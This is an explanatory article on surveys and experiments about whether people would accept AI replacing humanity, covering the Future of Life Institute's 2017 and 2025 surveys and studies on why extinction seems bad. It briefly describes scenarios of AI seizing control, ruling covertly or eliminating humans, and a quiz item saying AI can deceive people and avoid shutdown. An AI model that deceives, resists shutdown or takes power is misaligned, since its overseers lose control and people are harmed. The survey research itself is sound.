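# Would people accept AI replacing humanity? What surveys, experiments and public statements show about the public and technologists

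## What accepting replacement means and how surveys measure it

Researchers who study public opinion about artificial intelligence mostly ask how much people know about AI, whether they expect it to do good or harm, and how governments should regulate it. By 2023 pollsters were also asking whether AI might end the human race. Far fewer have asked whether people would mind if AI systems that were in some sense good took humanity's place. Successionism is the view that such a replacement would be acceptable or good, and some technologists hold it openly. Most versions of the question assume superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain.

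In AI surveys, "replacement" usually refers to jobs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, groups its questions about doctors and teachers under the replacement of human workers. In the debate over successionism, the word means that humans cease to exist and AI systems carry on in their place.

### Four scenarios and four attitudes

A pollster could describe at least four different futures to respondents, each in a sentence or two:

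- Replacement: Over two centuries people have fewer and fewer children, until no humans are left. AI systems carry on science, art and exploration in their place.
- Handover: Humans live on in comfort, but AI systems hold the power to make society's major decisions, including those on law, war and public spending.
- Coexistence: Humans share a society with AI systems that have standing of their own, and neither rules the other.
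- Merging: People join with AI through brain implants, and many later copy their minds into computers. After some generations nobody can say where the humans stop and the machines begin.

One person can accept some of these outcomes and reject others without contradiction. A woman who cares most that people govern themselves can welcome coexistence, allow merging for anyone who chooses it, and refuse both handover and replacement. Her neighbour cares mostly that the human family continues and that his grandchildren live well. He can tolerate handover, since humans survive it and may even prosper, but refuse replacement and merging. A pollster who learns their views on handover therefore knows little about their views on replacement, and a headline about AI "taking over" could be based on answers about either one.

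Merging is the hardest of the four to classify. Tech Policy Press' *digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* describes people digitising their own minds as one of two routes to "posthumans", the beings that might come after our species. Whether people see that as survival or death depends on whether they think an uploaded mind is the same person or a copy. The change could also begin without computers. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these ideas, describes in Salon (2023) a future in which genetic engineering produces a new species within a generation or two. Torres calls the end of our own species "terminal extinction", whatever comes after it.

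Survey questions need careful wording because "human extinction" does not mean the same thing to everyone. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Someone who uses the word this way could sincerely oppose human extinction and still be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear. The philosophy paper *‘Humanity’* argues that whether we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be. Asking about a future in which "no humans are left" avoids most of this ambiguity.

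Pollsters also have to decide which attitude to measure. A respondent might expect AI to replace humanity, not mind if it did, think replacement would be good, or believe we should build the AI that replaces us. Someone who expects replacement may be terrified of it, and someone who approves of it may still think nobody has the right to bring it about. In everyday English, "accept" can mean indifference, approval or resignation, so respondents who are asked only whether they would accept replacement have to choose which meaning to answer.

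Writers on the subject often combine these attitudes. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas might spread, describes ideologies that frame replacement as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". This description mixes a forecast that replacement will happen with a judgement that it would be good. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* groups people who are not bothered by human extinction with those who hope to cause it. The two may well overlap, but a survey that counted them together would overstate how many people want to bring extinction about.

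*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the field by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that studies of emerging technologies define "acceptance" and "support" in different ways and differ on whether either should include behaviour. Survey questions can also be ambiguous. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of Americans were very concerned that AI might end the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own US poll that April, observed that respondents could have taken the question to be about how likely the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. When Rethink Priorities asked instead how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, it estimated that 72% worried a little or not at all.

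Surveys can use separate questions to distinguish what people expect from what they want. The 2026 survey on anthropomorphic language has one item on whether human doctors will still be better than AI systems at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, and another on whether the respondent would still want a human doctor then. A questionnaire on replacement could use the same approach.

### How humanity ends, and its being gone

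Philosophers who write about extinction separate the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, roughly as one might separate dying from being dead. A person can object to the process because it involves killing, suffering or force, and to the state because there would be no more human beings and everything that depends on them would be over. If a pollster asks whether it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone on Earth and then ran the planet well, nearly everyone will say yes, but the pollster can't tell from that answer whether they object to the process, the state or both.

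Only a peaceful scenario can separate objections to the process of replacement from objections to the outcome. If nobody dies early, suffers or is coerced, any remaining resistance must concern the outcome. Philosophers who would agree about a massacre disagree about this case. Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s that there would be nothing bad about people everywhere freely deciding to have no children, even if the species ended as a result. A century earlier, Henry Sidgwick had called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy. In a 2019 experiment, psychologists examined what makes extinction bad.

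A truly peaceful end to humanity is hard to describe in a survey question. Instant, painless death avoids suffering but still cuts billions of lives short. Even a slow decline through voluntary childlessness may cause distress, because the last generations would know they were the last, and several philosophers have argued that this knowledge would take much of the meaning out of their lives. A careful pollster would have to state that the final generations are content.

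Replacement also complicates the question because AI systems remain after humans are gone. Respondents may mind the absence of humans less if AI systems continue human projects, or more if they see those systems as usurpers. To find out which, a researcher needs two peaceful scenarios that differ only in whether AI systems inhabit the world afterwards.

### Samples, experiments and the margin of error

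Researchers can measure these attitudes with representative surveys and vignette experiments. A representative survey estimates how many people in a population, such as all US adults, hold a view. Researchers select or weight the respondents to match that population. A vignette experiment tests what changes people's views. Researchers randomly assign participants to read versions of a short scenario that differ in one or more features, then compare the groups' answers.

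The best way to get a representative survey sample is to draw it at random, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection. This is expensive, and most researchers on AI opinion do not do it. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that 18% of 112 studies used probability samples of this kind. Another 39% used quotas or other adjustments to make their samples more representative, and 43% recruited people online with no adjustment.

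Weighting can correct much of the bias in a sample. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,523 US adults through Prolific, an online pool of study participants, and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered and passed attention checks. It then used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, race, income, education and party. But a model can only correct for the traits it includes. If people who sign up for online studies are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and income, the weighted results may still reflect that difference. A self-selected sample with no adjustment, such as a poll open to anyone who visits a website, can't reliably measure a population's views, however many people respond.

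With a random sample, chance error has a known size. For a share p of n respondents, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster drew many samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. If half of 2,000 respondents give a certain answer, p(1−p) is 0.25, and dividing that by 2,000 gives 0.000125. The square root is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The true share probably lies between 47.8% and 52.2%. For a subgroup of 200 people within the same survey, the margin is 6.9 points, so claims about what young men or churchgoers think need much more caution than the result for the full sample.

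The margin of error covers only chance, which is a problem when few people hold a view, as may be the case with replacement. If 5% of 2,000 respondents say they would accept it, the margin is only about 1 point, but some respondents in any poll answer carelessly or as a joke. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that about 4% of respondents will affirm nearly anything, including that lizard people run the world. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 4% to 7% of respondents from online opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive. In an opt-in sample, 5% acceptance could be mostly bogus answers.

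Careless respondents distort vignette experiments less, because they should turn up in every group at about the same rate. For example, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) split 302 participants between two versions of an AI's role. In one, the AI made sure people followed moral standards, and in the other it made the moral decisions itself. The average preference for the AI was 46.9 in the compliance version and 34.5 in the decision-making version. A rough 95% range for this 12-point gap, based on the group sizes and the spread of the scores, is 4 to 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Participants' comments fit the result, as those in the compliance group more often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives.

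An experiment like this can show that a feature made a difference among the people who took part even without a representative sample, but researchers need one to show what share of a country would accept the AI in either role. They can also vary several features of a scenario at once, which is called a factorial design.

### Why answers on unfamiliar subjects are fragile

Few people have a settled view on whether AI should succeed humanity, but survey respondents tend to answer anyway. In 2022 the polling firm Ipsos asked about a politician it had made up, and 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. One account in political science holds that people answer by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind. If so, earlier questions strongly affect the answers, because a respondent who has just spent five minutes on questions about killer robots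 will still have them in mind when asked about peaceful successors.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, 17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The answer scales also differed, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

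The gap was even larger on whether AI would do more good than harm. Monmouth University polled 805 US adults in early 2023 and found that 9% expected more good, while Rethink Priorities estimated 48% a few months later. Sampling error on 805 people is roughly 3.5 points, so it cannot explain a 39-point difference. Rethink Priorities was not sure of the cause, but noted that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have led people to imagine a more hostile machine. Any survey on replacement also has to describe AI, and its description can affect the answers.

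A "not sure" option lets people avoid inventing an opinion, but Dreksler and colleagues found "I don't know" options on only 11% of the questions in their database. Pew offers one on many of its AI questions. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed one of these on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. When Pew asked US adults whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, she said, 43% chose harm, 24% chose benefit and a third were not sure. She compared that third to undecided voters. If Pew had left out the option and the undecided had split as the others did, the result would have been 64% to 36%, and the public would have seemed far more decided than it was. The undecided share would probably be at least as large on replacement, which is much further from daily life.

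The last difficulty, specific to hypothetical scenarios, is that respondents may not believe a researcher's premise that the AI is benevolent and humanity ends peacefully. Yam was struck by how many people, writing in their own words about AI, brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films in which a machine turns on humans. This is indirect evidence, since Pew had not asked anyone to imagine a benevolent AI. Still, a person with those films in mind may assume that the AI is lying or will change, and reject the scenario for that reason. The researcher would then mistake distrust of machines for an objection to a world without humans. Disbelief could also increase acceptance, because someone who regards the whole scenario as science fiction loses nothing by accepting it.

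Researchers can check for this by asking respondents afterwards how likely they thought the AI was to stay benevolent, then comparing the answers of those who believed the premise with those who did not. Without this check, if the word "benevolent" hardly changes the answers, researchers cannot tell whether respondents disbelieved the premise or did not care if the successor was good.

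## Two surveys on superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute, 2017 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published two surveys about superintelligence. The first, in 2017, was an open online questionnaire that accompanied *Life 3.0*, a book by the institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. For the second, in 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 US adults. Only the 2017 survey included a future in which AI replaces humanity among its options, but its respondents were self-selected. The 2025 poll has a much better sample, but its questions were about building superhuman AI, not whether it should replace humanity.

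### The scenarios in *Life 3.0*

Tegmark's book describes twelve futures that might follow if superintelligence arrives, or if something prevents it. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017) podcast, he said that people who picture the future tend to dwell on gloomy outcomes, and that they also need positive visions of the society they would like. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, condensed each future into a sentence or two for the institute's website. Six of them involve AI systems that succeed humans, rule them or live beside them:

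- Descendants (replacement): AI systems replace humans but give them a "graceful exit". People see the AI systems as worthy descendants, much as parents take pride in a child who is cleverer than they are.
- Conquerors (replacement): AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand.
- Benevolent dictator (handover): AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.
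- Protector god (handover): A nearly all-powerful AI maximises human happiness, but intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control. It hides so well that many doubt it exists.
- Zookeeper (handover): An all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.
- Libertarian utopia (coexistence): Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live together peacefully thanks to property rights.

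The other six include an "enslaved god", a superintelligence that humans confine and put to work, and several worlds where superintelligence never appears. In one, a surveillance state bans the research; in another, people return to pre-technological life; in a third, humanity destroys itself first.

"Descendants" and "conquerors" both end with no humans, so someone who would accept only the first seems to object more to the process of replacement than to the outcome. But in Conn's summary of "descendants", the humans are proud of the AI systems, so someone could choose it just because its ending is happier. The summary doesn't specify whether the humans agreed to be replaced, how long the replacement took or whether the AI systems are conscious. It also describes the successors as worthy only in the view of the people they replace, so it would fit an AI whose only merit was skill at flattering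 them.

The benign versions of handover have a similar problem, because they differ in both secrecy and strictness. People under the benevolent dictator know who governs them, and most approve. Under the protector god, many people don't know they have a ruler, so they can neither consent nor object. A respondent who prefers the protector god might care more about feeling free than being free, or might dislike strict rules. A vignette experiment could vary secrecy and strictness separately.

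### What the 2017 survey asked, and of whom

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, covered the first 14,866 people to take part. They answered general questions about superintelligence and also voted on the twelve scenarios by stating which they preferred. Three of the general questions matter most here:

- "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI"? The survey explained this as general intelligence well above the human level.
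- "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?"
- Would respondents want an AI helper of their own to be conscious? The question explained that a conscious helper would have subjective experience, while a "zombie" could at best pretend to.

Other questions covered when AI might outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, whether that would be good, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos.

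Tegmark's text gives no percentages for these questions or the scenarios. He introduces a breakdown of people's preferences "so far" and promises regular updates, so the percentages a reader saw would have depended on who had answered by then.

Even exact percentages would be hard to interpret as views on replacement. The question about control assumes that superintelligence already exists, so people who never wanted it could still answer that humans should be in charge of it. A vote for machine control would be closer to accepting a handover of power than to accepting replacement, since the question doesn't mention humans disappearing.

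The question about consciousness concerns a helper, so a majority against conscious helpers would be little evidence of whether people want conscious successors. Someone might refuse a conscious helper because they do not want to own a being that can suffer, yet insist that any AI that outlives humanity be conscious, because otherwise nobody would be left to experience anything. Tegmark touched on both concerns in the podcast interview, saying that a helper robot that felt conscious would be in a very different ethical situation, and that a cosmos in which nobody experienced anything would be "a giant waste of space".

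The vote on scenarios comes closest to a direct question about replacement, but it recorded only which scenario each person liked best. Someone who chose the libertarian utopia could have found "descendants" either acceptable or appalling. With twelve options, an even split would also give each only about 8% of the votes. To measure acceptance, the institute would have had to ask people to rate each scenario separately.

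The sample is also a problem. In *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2017) invited the institute's subscribers to take the survey, and Tegmark encouraged everyone on the podcast to share their ideas on a companion website. The institute also offered its page in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian, so respondents could come from many countries. The survey had drawn more than 50,000 people by the end of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), but that figure may include visitors who did not finish it.

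Some readers of a book about superintelligence were surely keener on it than other people, but the institute was already known for its work on AI risk and may have attracted worried readers too. Open polls can also lean against AI. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46% of the more than 1,700 site readers polled believed that AI development must stop now because the risks are too great.

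### The 2025 poll of US adults

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on 2,000 online interviews conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm reached people by text message and through an online panel, weighted the sample to match the national population, and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It describes all respondents as randomly selected, but some came from the panel, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

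Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Tegmark called superintelligence in 2017. Examples in the description of superhuman AI included making scientific discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers and outmanoeuvring human organisations. Respondents also read that proponents of superhuman AI expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

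The firm then grouped people by how they thought each technology should be developed. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives some of the separate answers within those groups. Together they produce the following picture, in which the 34% comes from subtracting the 30% who chose "never" from the 64% whom the firm classed as "not bought in":

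| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the firm's classification | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines people who reject superhuman AI outright with people who would allow it on conditions. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the institute's campaign, presents the 64% as the share who want scientific agreement on safety first. It omits that nearly half of that group answered "never".

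The same press release quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This figure appears to include everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Those other respondents include about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, 16% whose position was ambiguous, and a few who took no position. Hardin also describes the 5% as the only supporters of the status quo, but Bryson Gillette counts all 16% in the bottom row as "bought in" to continued development under current conditions.

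Much of the resistance to superhuman AI also applies to expert-level AI. Among people who were not bought in to superhuman AI, only 18% were ambiguous or bought in on expert-level AI. Outright rejection differs more between the two levels, rising from 17% for expert-level AI to 30% for superhuman AI. This 13-point gap is the poll's best evidence that some people object to machines that surpass humans and not only to machines that match them, although the description's mention of extreme risks may explain part of it.

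The poll also shows that many people expect superhuman AI but oppose developing it under current conditions. While 67% thought that it would be developed, 23% thought that something would prevent it. Since 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, at least 31% of adults must both expect it and oppose its development under those conditions.

### What respondents made of extinction

Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate risks as good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Of those asked, 66% rated "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason and 23% rated it a bad one. Taken literally, the second figure means that nearly a quarter of US adults do not think the risk of human extinction counts against building superhuman AI.

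They probably did not all mean that. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter. Others may have misread the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and chosen "very bad" because extinction would be very bad. Between 22% and 24% called each of the six risks a bad reason, including the concentration of power and the loss of control over AI, which fits a general explanation of this kind. If many people had been specifically untroubled by extinction, it should have drawn more of these answers than the other risks did.

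The institute's summary lists "replacement" and "extinction" among respondents' top reasons against advanced AI. "Replacement" there means AI replacing human decision-making, which is closer to handover. Sixty-five percent called this a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The six risks all scored between 61% and 66%, so the poll gives little basis for ranking handover above or below extinction.

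Of the people who scored well on the firm's quiz about current AI capabilities, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The firm concludes that people who know more about AI recognise its risks more readily. But the quiz awarded points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already worried about AI had an advantage. Supporters of superhuman AI, however, were more likely than adults overall to claim advanced or expert knowledge of AI, with 36% doing so.

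All the possible benefits listed were for people, such as scientific progress, abundance and an end to disease, ageing and death. The item closest to merging was "expanding human capabilities and consciousness", which 53% considered a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 23% a bad one. No item covered the idea that AI systems might be worth creating for their own sake, so the results can't distinguish a successionist who wanted development as quickly as possible from someone who wanted the same thing in order to cure cancer.

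### Why the two surveys cannot show a change of opinion

Even if most of the 2017 respondents said they wanted superintelligence, comparing that result with the 64% from 2025 would not show that people had turned against it, because the samples differed. The 2017 respondents came from several countries and had sought out a survey about AI. Without a representative survey that asked the same questions in 2017, we can't calculate how far their views were from those of US adults.

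Opinion may really have changed in those eight years. In 2017 Tegmark said that some researchers expected superhuman AI within decades, while others thought it would take centuries or never arrive. In 2025, 49% of US adults expected it within five years, and 46% used AI tools at least weekly. People may well be warier of superhuman AI when they expect it in their own lifetimes than when they think it is generations away.

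In a representative survey nearer to 2017, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) and the polling firm YouGov found that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it. But this result concerned AI in general. *High-level machine intelligence*, which covers the survey's questions about more advanced systems, defines these as machines that outperform the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The 2025 poll was about machines that outperform the best humans, so even these two representative surveys do not measure the same attitude.

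The wording of the questions matters too. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports on a YouGov poll of 1,118 US voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, only 30% chose "never". The 33-point gap is probably due more to the different questions than to the difference between voters and all adults. The 2025 poll let people support development once it was shown to be safe, and some who chose that option might otherwise have chosen prevention.

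The Future of Life Institute's two questions differ in the same way. In 2017 it asked whether people wanted superintelligence to exist, and in 2025 it asked how superhuman AI should be developed. Someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence one day, but thinks nobody should build it yet, could answer yes to the 2017 question and still count as "not bought in" in 2025. If the 2025 respondents had been asked the 2017 question, the 16% who were bought in would presumably have said yes and the 30% who chose "never" would have said no. The 34% with conditions and the 16% with ambiguous views could have answered either way, depending on how they understood the question, so between 16% and 66% of the 2025 respondents could have said that they wanted superintelligence.

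## An experiment on what makes human extinction bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) varied the details of a catastrophe to test several possible reasons why people would mind the end of humanity. Neither of the Future of Life Institute's surveys can show those reasons. None of the experiment's scenarios included AI successors, but the results show which considerations affect people's judgements about extinction. The researchers report 2,507 participants from the British public, the US public and the University of Oxford, although the samples they describe add up to 2,485.

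In the first experiment, 78% of 183 US adults said that human extinction would be bad. When asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, participants gave an average rating of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. The later experiments compared extinction with a catastrophe that some people survive.

### Parfit's comparison

The comparison comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who set out three outcomes in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*:

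1. The world is at peace.
2. A nuclear war kills 99% of people.
3. A nuclear war kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought peace was the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst, and he expected few people to disagree. He was interested in which difference was greater, the one between peace and 99% dying or the one between 99% and 100%. Although the first involves far more deaths, Parfit thought the second was greater, because the survivors of a terrible war could rebuild and their descendants could have a very long future. He predicted that most people would disagree with him about this, as Schubert notes in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, but nobody had tested the prediction.

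The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made what he considers a conservative estimate that at least 10^16 more people could live if humanity survives. That is over a million future people for each person alive today.

Schubert and his co-authors made three changes to Parfit's outcomes. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and they did not specify the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible.

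Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between no deaths and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

A little algebra shows what this answer measures. Let H be the harm to people now alive if the catastrophe strikes all of them, and let L be whatever further loss only extinction brings. If harm rises in proportion to the number of victims, and humanity fully recovers from the middle outcome, the first 80% costs 0.8H and the last 20% costs 0.2H + L. The last 20% is worse when

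0.2H + L > 0.8H, or L > 0.6H

So someone who thinks losing humanity's future would be half as bad as everyone's death cares a good deal about that future, but doesn't count as finding extinction uniquely bad. With Parfit's original 99%, L would have to exceed 0.98H, so the change to 80% made it easier to agree with him.

### Five versions of the catastrophe

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the scenario, and then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans:

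- Basic: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% or 100% of the world's population.
- Zebras: The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- Sterilisation: Nobody is killed, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children.
- Reminder: The deaths are the same as in the basic version, but the text asks participants to remember the long-term consequences. It explains that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
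- Good future: Unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, after a period of recovery if 80% have died. If everyone dies, there will never be humans again, and all human knowledge and culture will disappear.

Two other groups read only the basic and good-future versions: 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or would drastically limit its potential. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes as expected.

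| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction held in the basic version, where about four in five members of the public thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. The researchers suspected that sympathy for the victims was drawing attention away from the future. They tested this with zebras, chosen because their extinction would have little effect on people, and expected participants to feel less for each victim. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose by 21 points in Britain and 16 in the US. This fits their explanation, but people are also used to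 hearing about endangered animals as species, and may have judged the zebras that way out of habit.

The reminder drew attention to what would follow the deaths without changing the deaths themselves. It roughly doubled the share in both countries, although most participants could have worked out for themselves that humanity cannot recover from extinction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect long-term consequences unless prompted to think about them. The reminder also put the words "the long-term consequences" in bold, which hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind and may have influenced some participants. Even with the reminder, half of the British group and 61% of the Americans thought that the first 80% mattered more.

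Among people focused on existential risk, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, without any prompting. The researchers recruited them through social media groups on existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They see the result as a sign that their measure captures a belief that motivates people in real life. But many in this small, self-selected group had probably met Parfit's argument before, so they may have adopted the belief after joining the movement.

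People who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order never reached the main question. This excluded 44 of 257 people in the British basic version. Some of them probably misread the instructions, but the group would also have included anyone who preferred extinction to a world of bereaved survivors, or who thought the world would be better without us. The percentages in the table therefore leave out the people who might have been most comfortable with human extinction.

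These exclusions could also have distorted the comparisons between versions. Among the students, they removed 34% of those assigned to the basic version but only 15% of those assigned to the good-future version, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. The main result still holds if we count everyone assigned to each version. The share who found extinction uniquely bad then rises from 24% in the basic version to 65% in the good-future version among students, and from 19% to 67% among the British participants.

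### Taking away the killing

Of the five versions, sterilisation comes closest to a peaceful end to humanity, because everyone becomes sterile but people now alive can live out their lives. In Britain, twice as many participants found extinction uniquely bad in this version as in the basic one, a rise of 23 percentage points (with a rough 95% range of 14 to 32).

The American rise was only 10 points, with a range of about 0 to 20, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both countries' results are consistent with a true effect of around 17 points in each. So removing the killing probably changes people's answers, but the size of the change is much less certain than for the good-future version.

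This rise can happen even if people don't find a peaceful extinction worse than a violent one, because the measure compares two steps, and removing the killing shrinks the harm to people now alive. Suppose that someone puts this harm at 100 when everyone dies, and the further loss from extinction at 30. The first 80% of deaths then counts for 80 and the last 20% for 50 (20 plus the further loss), so they choose the first 80% as the greater harm. If they put the harm of universal sterility at 40 and the further loss still at 30, the first 80% counts for 32 and the last 20% for 38, so they choose the last 20%.

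The result suggests that many people object to something besides the killing. Someone who cared only about the number of victims would think it worse to lose the first 80% of people than the last 20%, whether the victims were killed or sterilised. In the sterilisation version, 47% of the British group and 29% of the Americans chose the last 20% as worse, so they seem to have seen a further loss in the end of humanity itself. The others may also have seen that loss but given it less weight.

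Sterilisation is still not as peaceful a scenario as a study of replacement would need. A catastrophe makes people sterile without their consent, and many would grieve for the children they had hoped to have. If everyone is sterile, the last generation will also grow old with nobody younger to run hospitals or grow food. Participants who thought of this would have had a reason other than the loss of the species to consider sterilising the last 20% especially bad.

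Participants may also have thought that the last generations would find less meaning in their lives, as some philosophers expect. Samuel Scheffler, for example, predicts "profound dismay" if humanity became infertile, according to *After the Meteor Strike* in the London Review of Books.

A later paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked more directly about painless extinction. Participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average thought both were bad. In the three samples asked about extinction within the next 100 years (two American and one Chinese), 66% to 70% called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and 21% to 27% said it was neither.

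The samples were small, at 143 to 251 people each, and came from online panels. The share who called extinction good is not much higher than the 4% to 7% of bogus answers that Pew found in such samples, so few of these people may have meant it. Carelessness is less likely to explain the roughly one quarter who thought extinction neither good nor bad. Most participants assumed that extinction would involve a catastrophe and great suffering, so more of them might well have given neutral answers if the question had specified a gentle end.

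### What people think they would lose

The good-future version had the largest effect. In both countries, the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad was about 27 percentage points higher than in the version with only the reminder. Schubert and colleagues infer that people care about the quality of the future as well as its length.

The contrast does not completely isolate the effect of the future's quality. The reminder told participants that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, while the good-future text said that it would. Only the good-future text mentioned the loss of all human knowledge and culture. These differences may account for some of the 27 points, but the results do not show how many.

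The preliminary survey of 183 Americans offers some separate support for the researchers' view. On average, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, but those who expected a better future also tended to consider extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51, which is strong for a survey of attitudes). Optimism about the future may not be what makes extinction seem worse, though, because people who are fond of humanity might both expect great things of it and hate the thought of losing it.

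If expectations matter, the same person might see the loss of humanity's future as worse when they are hopeful about the world than when they are pessimistic. Schubert suggests that lay views on extinction may be "relatively unstable".

### Would a flourishing successor make up for the loss?

The implications of the good-future result for AI succession depend on why people care about that future. If they care about the happy lives, knowledge and culture it would contain, the end of humanity might seem less bad to them if AI systems lived well and kept human knowledge alive. But people may instead care that there are humans to enjoy that future, because humans are their own kind, in which case even the most admirable successor would not make up for the main loss.

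The experiment cannot distinguish these motives, because every good future in it was a human one. When everyone died, humans, their happiness and their culture vanished together. Two participants, Ana and Ben, might both put the harm of killing everyone at 100 and the further loss from extinction at 90. Ana's 90 comes entirely from the lost happiness and culture, while half of Ben's comes from the absence of humans. Both give the same answer in the good-future version, since 90 is more than 60. If AI systems could supply all the happiness and culture, Ana's further loss would fall to zero and Ben's to 45.

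Some later findings fit Ana's view. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants and found that people think it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. The participants' view conflicts with Jan Narveson's claim that we are "neutral about making happy people". If extra happy lives are good in themselves, happy AI lives could be good too. But the experiments were about people, and participants may not have extended the principle to machines. The 2019 survey also found much weaker support for the principle. When it asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was only just above the midpoint.

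Other evidence is closer to Ben's view. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people would prefer 1 million humans at a time for 300,000 years to 1 billion at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and the total happiness were the same in both futures, so participants seem to value humanity's continued existence for some other reason. They may be attached to humans, or they may hope that a longer history would leave more time for discovery and art, which AI systems might continue.

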